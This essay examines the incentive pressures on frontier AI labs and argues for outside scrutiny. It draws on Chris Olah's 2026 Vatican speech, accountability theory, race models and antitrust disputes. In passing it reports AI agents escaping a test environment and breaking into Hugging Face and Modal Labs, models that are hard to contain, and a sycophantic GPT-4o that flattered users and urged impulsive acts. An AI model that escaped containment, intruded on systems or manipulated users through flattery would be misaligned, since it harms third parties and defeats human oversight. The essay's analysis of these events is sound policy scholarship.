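# Incentive pressures on frontier AI labs and the case for outside scrutiny

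## The argument for outside scrutiny

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of tests, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, even if it hasn't changed. The labs decide what to train, which dangers to test for and when a model is safe enough to release, and they lose time and income when they delay a release. This is a conflict of interest, because their own gain could bias a judgement they owe to others. Companies in other industries face the same problem, but Brundage and colleagues say that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products,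 company accounts or food supply chains. People disagree about who should check AI systems and whether it would make much difference.

### Olah's speech at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah made the case for outside critics in the Vatican's Synod Hall, at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI and the human person. Leo XIV had signed it ten days earlier, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Olah runs the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models. Fortune (2026) describes him as a devout evangelical in his Toronto youth who later became an atheist. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that he had considered withdrawing from the event.

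Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, began by saying that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named four sources of pressure: the need to survive as a business, the need to keep up with the best research, competition between states, and the pride and ambition of the people involved. Pride and ambition fit slightly oddly with the rest, because they act on people rather than companies and would persist in a lab with no investors. He also said that many people in the labs sincerely want to do right, but that they "will always be influenced by those incentives". An incentive pressure in this sense is a reward or penalty that pushes a lab or its staff towards a choice, whatever they intend.

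Olah therefore called for people "outside those incentives" who pay close attention and will say hard things. At the end of the speech he listed religious communities, scholars, governments and civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions and universities). He wanted "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Anthropic's published version of the speech adds "all people of good will" to the list and includes a call for critics who "insist on safety". Neither phrase appears in the Vatican's text, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), which does not contain the word "safety". Olah's argument is broader than one about safety alone, since "doing the right thing" covers a good deal more.

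In the middle of the speech he gave a different reason for bringing in outsiders, one that would hold even if the labs faced no bad incentives. Computer scientists, he said, are the wrong people to settle alone what character an AI model should have or how it ought to deal with the world. He then put three questions to the Church:

- If AI displaces human labour on a very large scale, how will the gains reach people outside the handful of wealthy nations that develop it? He called this an unsolved problem.
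- What would it look like for people and families to flourish once AI models are everywhere?
- What are the models? His team keeps finding structures that resemble results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear or grief. He said he did not know what that means.

These three questions invite the Church to contribute ideas rather than judge whether a lab has behaved well, while the closing request invites it to criticise. Someone can think about human flourishing without a lab's test results, but probably needs them to judge a decision to release a model. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, accepted the invitation "to walk together", and added that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those with expertise. That is an adequate reply to the three questions, but it is less clear how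 it answers a call for informed critics.

### The five premises

Olah was giving a short speech and left steps out, as anyone would. Written out in full, the argument needs something like the following.

Premise 1: Incentives can pull frontier labs away from safety.

Premise 2: Good intentions and internal rules do not cancel that pull.

Premise 3: Governments are needed as a check on the labs, but they are not sufficient.

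Premise 4: Other outsiders can be independent enough and informed enough to judge what the labs do.

Premise 5: Their judgement changes what the labs do.

Conclusion: People outside both the labs and government should have a lasting part in examining and criticising the labs.

Olah states premise 1 directly, with the hedge "can sometimes". His statement is some evidence for it, because he has seen these pressures from inside and is conceding a point against his own company. It is harder to say how much, because such candour also helps a company's reputation, and The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reports that Anthropic was then in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. The speech is a good reason to look for these pressures, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

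Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", after authoritarian governments. His warning gives premise 1 less support than it first appears to, because his reasons start from what the companies control, such as large datacenters, and a company with excellent incentives would still hold that power.

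Only half of premise 2 is in the speech. Olah says that sincerity does not remove the influence of incentives, but he does not discuss internal rules, such as the powers of a company's board or its safety framework. A safety framework is the published document in which a lab sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One could accept his claim about sincerity and still think that well-made rules keep the influence within bounds. Hospitals and courts also employ ambitious people, and their procedures often limit the effects of that ambition. Saying that labs are "influenced" is too weak to support the conclusion, which requires incentives strong enough to change decisions despite the lab's own safeguards.

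Olah does not state premise 3. He mentions governments once, in a list of critics he would like to have, and does not say what they can or cannot do. Yet his conclusion depends on their falling short. If governments could do the whole job, a speech about bad incentives would naturally end with a call for regulation, and there would be little reason to address it to cardinals. In an opinion piece published five days later, Wagman (2026) set Olah's words beside Amodei's and asked what Silicon Valley and the Holy See know "that governments do not". The best support for premise 3 in the speech is indirect, and Olah did not draw the inference himself. Geopolitical pressure comes at least partly from states, and a government that wants its own country's labs to win is not wholly outside the incentives.

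In premise 4, he asks for the right kind of critic without showing that any exist. Critics tend not to be both independent and well informed. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's statements about its own systems draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflict of interest but lack the access they need to assess the risks. Labs usually give outsiders access under individually negotiated contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, so a critic may have to give up some independence to become informed.

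Olah argues least for premise 5. He speaks of "push and pull" and hopes that outsiders will move events in a better direction, but he does not explain how criticism would change a lab's decisions. This omission is awkward because he starts from the claim that incentives sway even sincere people, and a critic who only persuades such people leaves the incentives unchanged. To have a lasting effect, criticism would have to change the incentives, for example by driving away a lab's customers or recruits or reducing its political goodwill, or else reach somebody with the power to give the lab orders. Olah may well believe something like this, but he does not say so in the speech.

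### Scrutiny, oversight, audit and regulation

Olah asked for scrutiny, which means examining and publicly judging a lab's conduct, with or without any power to change it. A newspaper column or an encyclical can be scrutiny. Oversight is more demanding, because it is continuing scrutiny by someone who has a right to information or a power to require changes. Press accounts made his request sound stronger than it was. Fortune wrote that outside critics "must supervise the industry", and The Next Web described him as "calling for outside oversight". He did not use the words "supervise" or "oversight", or mention audits, regulation or accountability.

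An audit is a structured check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two parts of an audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a lab's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An organisation that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack is evaluating it, and the result becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with the lab's own policy or an industry standard. The audits they propose would combine both activities and give auditors deep access to non-public information. They concede that audits achieve little unless meaningful standards exist and companies have strong reasons to comply. A company can also commission a single audit and never repeat it, so an audit does not necessarily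 provide oversight.

Scholars use "regulation" more loosely. In *What is regulation?*, Koop and Lodge (2015) reviewed twenty heavily cited articles from each of six social sciences and found remarkably few explicit definitions, but they did find a shared core. Typically, a public body intervenes deliberately and directly in the economic activities of private ones by setting binding standards, monitoring compliance and punishing breaches. Broader usages include taxes, subsidies or even social norms. Under the core meaning, neither a pope nor a lab's own voluntary safety framework can regulate the lab. Koop and Lodge also report a view, which they trace to Barry Mitnick and Philip Selznick, that regulators steer an activity the community values and wants to keep. In that usage, critics who want frontier development to stop altogether are not asking for regulation.

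### Bovens on accountability

"Accountability" is the hardest of these words to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it much more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament or a court.

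A company that publishes a blog post about its safety work has not given an account in Bovens's sense, because it chose what to include and addressed nobody in particular. Bovens requires an obligation to give the account, but the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, and he allows for voluntary audits. He also requires that consequences be possible, but they need not follow, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. His example is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by coverage of allegations against her.

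The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on a minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. He calls accountability vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal when the actor answers more or less voluntarily to society or to its equals.

Transparency, consultation and some forms of control do not amount to accountability. Transparency gives a forum material to work with but does not create a forum. Consultation, which includes Olah's three questions for the Church, takes place before a decision and does not require the actor to justify what it has done or anyone to judge it. Control is broader than accountability, because a government can direct a lab's behaviour with an order or a subsidy without asking it to explain anything.

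Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition is now commonly extended to private companies. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts his definition and makes the standards of judgement an explicit element. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reduces accountability to a forum that can obtain information, discuss it with the actor and impose sanctions. It also discusses Hoffman and Beato, who think developers should not need permission to deploy AI. On their view, customers would presumably act as the forum by refusing to deal with a developer that serves them badly. This is a weak forum, because customers can impose a consequence by leaving but may never hear an explanation or have the chance to ask for one.

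In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of the actor, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets somebody else hold the actor to account. Olah's speech is fair evidence of the virtue in one co-founder of one lab, but it doesn't show that the mechanism exists, since a lab could be open and willing to listen without being answerable to anyone.

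### A pope, a hired evaluator and a court

The table applies Bovens's elements to three outsiders who might judge a frontier lab.

| Element | Pope | Hired evaluator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab must explain itself | No | As far as the contract requires | Yes, once there is a case |
| The forum can ask questions | Yes, but the lab may ignore them | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, and it can compel answers |
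| The forum can pass judgement | Yes, on any subject | Yes, but the lab may influence publication | Yes, on the legal dispute before it |
| Consequences may follow | Informal ones | Mostly through other people | Damages, fines or orders |

A pope can judge as broadly and as harshly as he likes, but no lab has a duty to appear before him. Olah came to Rome because the Vatican invited him, and he did not have to defend any particular decision of Anthropic's and did not do so. Papal disapproval has real consequences in Bovens's sense, since lost reputation counts, but they depend on how other people react. This is scrutiny, which could grow into horizontal accountability if labs came to feel that they owed the Church regular explanations. Bovens was unsure whether interest groups and charities were full accountability forums, because they often have no way to pass judgement or impose a sanction.

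A hired evaluator's contract gives it access that outside critics lack, but also limits what it can investigate. Those limits can remain even when the evaluator is unpaid. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took no payment for its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, the AI systems involved in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This removed one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still had a say in what Redwood investigated. Their agreement confined the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended.

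A court has every element of accountability and does not need the lab's invitation. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed legal standards. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI, since Brundage and colleagues describe the standards of care for deploying such systems as unsettled. Courts also have to wait for somebody to bring a case. If a lab rushes a release under commercial pressure, as Olah worries it might, and happens to harm nobody, it will probably never have to explain itself to a judge.

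The following sections test the five premises in order, starting with whether commercial pressure and the race with competitors pull labs away from safety.

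## Commercial pressure and the race between labs

Premise 1, that incentives can pull frontier labs away from safety, combines two separate mechanisms. Commercial pressure is the need to earn and raise money. A lab with no competitors would still face it, because investors and suppliers expect payment. Race pressure comes from rivals. If one lab spends an extra three months testing a model, another may take the lead. A lab that cared about being first would face this pressure even if it had a rich patron and no customers.

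*To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, models two separate disadvantages for developers who follow safe procedures. They pay an extra cost, and they move more slowly than developers who ignore those procedures. A subsidy for safety testing would cover the cost but not make up the lost time. A rule requiring every lab to test for the same period would remove the speed disadvantage, but each lab would still have to pay for its own testing.

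Commercial pressure and the race between labs can each make the other worse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a firm's capability as how quickly its talent, money and other resources would let it develop AI if it took no precautions. By that description, a lab that loses revenue may fall behind in research and then have a weaker product to sell.

### Anthropic's finances

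Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its filings show its revenue and costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs it far more than capacity under multi-year deals. The net loss of $23.3 billion overstates the problem, since most of it is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

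Anthropic's spending commitments show the commercial pressure more clearly than its losses do. The company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Meanwhile, quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' cheaper models may be the reason, in which case the race between labs was already affecting Anthropic's finances.

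Anthropic could probably hold back a model for two months without going under. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owed on these commitments over the following year. Olah's phrase about the need to survive as a business therefore slightly overstates the pressure on his own company in late 2026. But the company does need to grow, because commitments on this scale make sense only if revenue keeps multiplying, and revenue depends on releasing models that customers prefer to competitors' models. Anthropic also chose much of this pressure by signing long contracts for data centres, which leave its future managers less free to wait.

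The accounts cover only one lab. Google DeepMind presumably faces a different form of commercial pressure, since its parent company makes large profits from advertising. The accounts also don't record any decision in which money was put ahead of safety. They support only the first half of premise 1, that the pressure exists and is large.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure on several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins.

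The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − L. The rival doesn't want a disaster either, so it would go just below that level and no further. It would then win, with a chance of success of about s − L. If it holds back and lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival gets 1 − e from that success, or s(1 − e) on average. So undercutting pays the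 rival when

s − L > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, and so it settles at

s = min(1, L/e).

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2 before the rival gains by undercutting it, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The paper does not spell out the comparison behind this result. If the leader chose 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3, and a roughly 30% chance of success is better for it than losing, which would give it nothing. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, because the rival could then win only by dropping to 0.2, and its payoff would be 0.2 whether it undercut or not.

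Both teams know the odds and would prefer a safer race, but the leader takes an 80% risk because being more careful would leave the decision to the other team.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a minimum level of safety that somebody enforces on every team. Adding one, which goes beyond their paper but uses the same reasoning, changes the outcome a good deal. Call the floor m. The leader is now secure in either of two situations: when the rival has no wish to undercut it (s is at most L/e), or when the rival has no room to, because winning would take it below the floor (s is at most m + L). The leader can choose whichever allows more safety:

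s = min(1, max(L/e, m + L)).

The table gives the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Enforced floor (m) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | None | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |

The leader ends up above the floor because it can use its whole lead for extra safety once the rival cannot go lower. But a weak floor may have no effect. For example, with enmity of 0.5, any floor up to 0.2 leaves the leader's safety level unchanged at 0.4.

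The safety floor also has to bind the rival. Suppose enmity is 1 and only the leader promises a safety level of 0.5, which it keeps. The rival then wins at just under 0.3. The leader loses the race, but everyone else is slightly better off, because under pressure the leader would have chosen 0.2. If the leader promises only 0.3, the rival wins at just under 0.1, and the promise makes a disaster more likely. A lab that is a little more careful than the race allows therefore may not help anybody.

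### When rivals know each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. They compare teams that know everybody's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's. They assume that capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, where a high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows anything and about 67% if everybody knows everything. Two teams that know they are almost level skip nearly all safety precautions because they can tell that doing so would change the result, which teams without that information can't tell.

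Total ignorance is always safest in the model, but partial knowledge is sometimes riskier than full knowledge. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 78% if each team knows only its own capability and about 67% if all capabilities are public. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. In the first example, going from two ignorant teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%.

This complicates the case for well-informed outsiders, because an evaluator who publishes how capable each lab's AI systems are could intensify the race. I think this risk is smaller than the model implies.

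The worry applies mainly to unreleased models, because labs can test each other's products on the day of release, and outsiders add little to what rivals know about a public model. The finding also concerns knowledge of capabilities, and an evaluator could report on a lab's precautions without revealing how strong its next model is.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The model describes one race with one winner. Real labs release models again and again, and the company in second or third place still earns billions, so losing a round is much less damaging than in the model. Repetition doesn't necessarily make the race safer, though. Armstrong and colleagues expect that in a race that takes time, teams will keep trimming their precautions slightly in response to one another.

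Safety and speed also do not trade off in a simple way. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and helps to sell it, while some takes months and gains the lab nothing. Labs also cannot set their chance of disaster directly. They choose tests and safeguards and have to guess what risk remains, so a lab can end up with far less safety than it intended.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a more basic assumption in the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this overstates the prize, leaves out the dangers that racing itself creates, and ignores the chance that one side's racing provokes the other. If that is right,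 a lab that races is partly mistaken about its own interests, and good arguments could change its mind. Arguments would not be enough under the race model, because there the leader already understands the danger perfectly.

Experiments can check whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback for any player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

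Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not behave significantly more safely than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely after both players had chosen safely, but this effect was only just significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

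A pattern found after the main predictions have failed needs a second experiment before anyone relies on it. The participants were also playing for themselves in a short game, with no board, customers or safety staff. Still, responding to an opponent's last move is the sort of behaviour that would produce a ratchet. The lack of difference between 60% and 90% is also a reason not to assume that people in a race will slow down simply because the danger has grown.

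### Decisions about releases

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one release decision in unusual detail. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

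Before OpenAI launched the new version of its model, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched despite the testers' concerns because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April, realised by that Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback to the previous version the next day.

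This is fairly good evidence for premise 1, but not for its crudest version, in which someone decides that money matters more than safety. OpenAI's account does not mention a competitor, a deadline or revenue, and a charity that relied on the same tests might have made the same mistake. However, the deciding measure was whether users liked the product. A company has obvious reasons to measure that well, but OpenAI had not built a good measure of a fault that users might enjoy. On this reading, commercial pressure had its effect well before the decision, by shaping what the company had learned to measure.

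Testing time would be more direct evidence, because a lab in a hurry can shorten its tests without changing any written rule. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year or so after the model launched in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. It lists the kinds of tests each update went through but does not say how many days the testers had. A company with enough staff can test small changes carefully on a fast schedule, so the pace alone proves little.

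By late 2026 the labs faced a different decision, about whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, because the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

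These people know the companies from inside, and speaking to a reporter probably did not help their careers. But they are anonymous, and worried staff are more likely to talk than contented ones. They also mostly describe a fear about a future choice. The companies' behaviour, as Mills reports it, is some evidence against that fear, since both were holding back models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

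There are also earlier examples of restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. So labs can stop for a while under race pressure, at least after an alarming incident. Premise 1 is that incentives can pull labs away from safety, which doesn't mean they always will.

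Holding back a release also removes less of the pressure than it seems to. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. A lab can keep competing by using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, while customers and outside critics see nothing. The public might then find it harder to tell whether the lab was acting out of caution or only keeping its work secret.

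### Whether safety sells

Someone could accept all of this and still think competition is good for safety overall. Companies want AI systems that follow instructions and keep information confidential, and a lab whose model embarrasses its customers will lose them. Engineers often care about who they work for. If safety attracts customers and staff, commercial pressure should push labs towards it. Rivalry should also lead labs to copy each other's good practices, even though it tempts them to cut corners.

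Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a version of this view, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

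Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't give figures or name the practices that spread this way. He concedes that competition can drive a race to the bottom, a danger he calls "very real". He also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, although being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that follows the strategy therefore has a safety reason for doing what its investors want anyway, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether that reason influences its decisions.

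The better reply to the objection is that the harm may fall on people who aren't the lab's customers. A lab has a strong reason to stop its model from leaking a customer's files, because the customer will complain and perhaps leave. But if an agent breaks into the computers of a company that has no dealings with the lab, that company has no contract to cancel. OpenAI lost training time and got bad publicity from the Hugging Face incident, but those losses need not match the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that the economic damage had been minimal. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

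At that size, another problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. As a made-up example, suppose releasing a model a few months early would earn a lab $5 billion but carry a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, but if everything the lab owns is worth $150 billion, its own expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $1.5 billion. Releasing early would therefore be good for the lab even though it's bad for the world, and well-meaning people who calculate correctly could still choose to do it. In the race model, a winner that causes a disaster gets nothing, so the model leaves this problem out. A team that could keep some of its winnings while other people paid for the damage would have even more reason to undercut its rival.

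Market pressure also doesn't correct harms that customers can't see or don't mind. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, so at first the market rewarded its sycophancy. Similarly, recruits can favor the lab with better safety practices only if they know what each lab's practices are.

The objection narrows premise 1. Competition probably makes labs careful about faults that annoy customers and can be traced to the lab. Commercial incentives work against safety mainly when the harm falls on people other than the lab's customers, exceeds what the lab could pay, or stays hidden until long after the sale. Customers are also least useful as critics in these cases.

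### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

If every lab would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone, the natural solution is for them to agree to slow down together. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

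In his September essay, Amodei turned this into a three-step plan. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to take this step on its own. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

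The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. An agreement to release better products more slowly is close to what the law exists to prevent. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and six days later subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four named plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Much of their case rests on the favourable public responses that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each gave on the day the essay was published.

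Four executives have said that a slowdown would be good, but that is not an agreement to slow down, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that one existed. The suit could still discourage the labs from making one, since lawyers would probably advise them against meeting privately about release dates. The plaintiffs' position is fairly close to Amodei's on the main point. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption, and their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies govern its safety.

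Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The idea had some support in Congress, where senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

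Other opponents doubted the labs' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, questioned the labs' sincerity in asking for more safety rules and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the campaign for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

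This suspicion is reasonable, and it's hard to settle by asking who would benefit. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would preserve the leader's lead. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Antitrust policy, by contrast, generally aims for more competitors and smaller leads. An executive who sincerely accepted the model could therefore ask for much the same antitrust exemption as one who only wanted to protect a monopoly.

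Part of the disagreement may come from people having different agreements in mind. Law360 describes companies seeking a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for some conversations. If two labs tell each other how their agents escaped from a test, both become safer and customers lose little, whereas a joint promise not to release a stronger model before next summer restricts what customers can buy. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, Miller holds that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption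 is needed, because existing antitrust principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. That answer would suit an exchange of safety information better than a promise to delay a model.

Even a lawful agreement would need somebody to enforce it. In the worked example, the floor of 0.5 raised the leader's safety to 0.7 because the rival could not go below it. If the two labs had only promised to respect the floor, the rival could have dropped to just under 0.5, won, and done better than by keeping its promise. Some labs' safety frameworks also allow them to relax their own rules if a competitor does, and an agreement between labs that can't check on each other could fail in the same way. Amodei seems to accept this, since he calls outside evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In November he reported that Anthropic had begun working with such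 evaluators, and he proposed legislation that would require them, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how far labs may let AI improve itself.

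## Good intentions and internal safeguards

Premise 2 is that neither good intentions nor a lab's internal rules cancel the pull of incentives. Olah argued only for the claim about intentions. He listed pride and ambition among the pressures on labs, and these are harder to detect than commercial pressure because they don't appear in a lab's accounts. A researcher who would never take a bribe may still badly want to be one of the people who built the first human-level AI.

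### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is thinking that favours the conclusion a person already wants, usually without their noticing. It often works through uneven standards of proof. Someone who hopes a model is safe will accept a reassuring test result but will check a worrying one for flaws in the test. Suppose a team gets 50 results of each kind, and a close check would find a flaw in 20 of each. If the team checks only the worrying results and discards the flawed ones, it ends up with 50 reassuring results and 30 worrying ones, without anyone having lied or misjudged a test.

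*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, points out that most people think of such conflicts as deliberate corruption, although research suggests that the bias is more often unconscious. The sincerity of people in the labs, which Olah vouched for, is therefore little evidence that their judgement is sound. Cain also cites a medical study in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. People in a lab may make the same exception for colleagues they like and respect.

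### "Better us than someone less careful"

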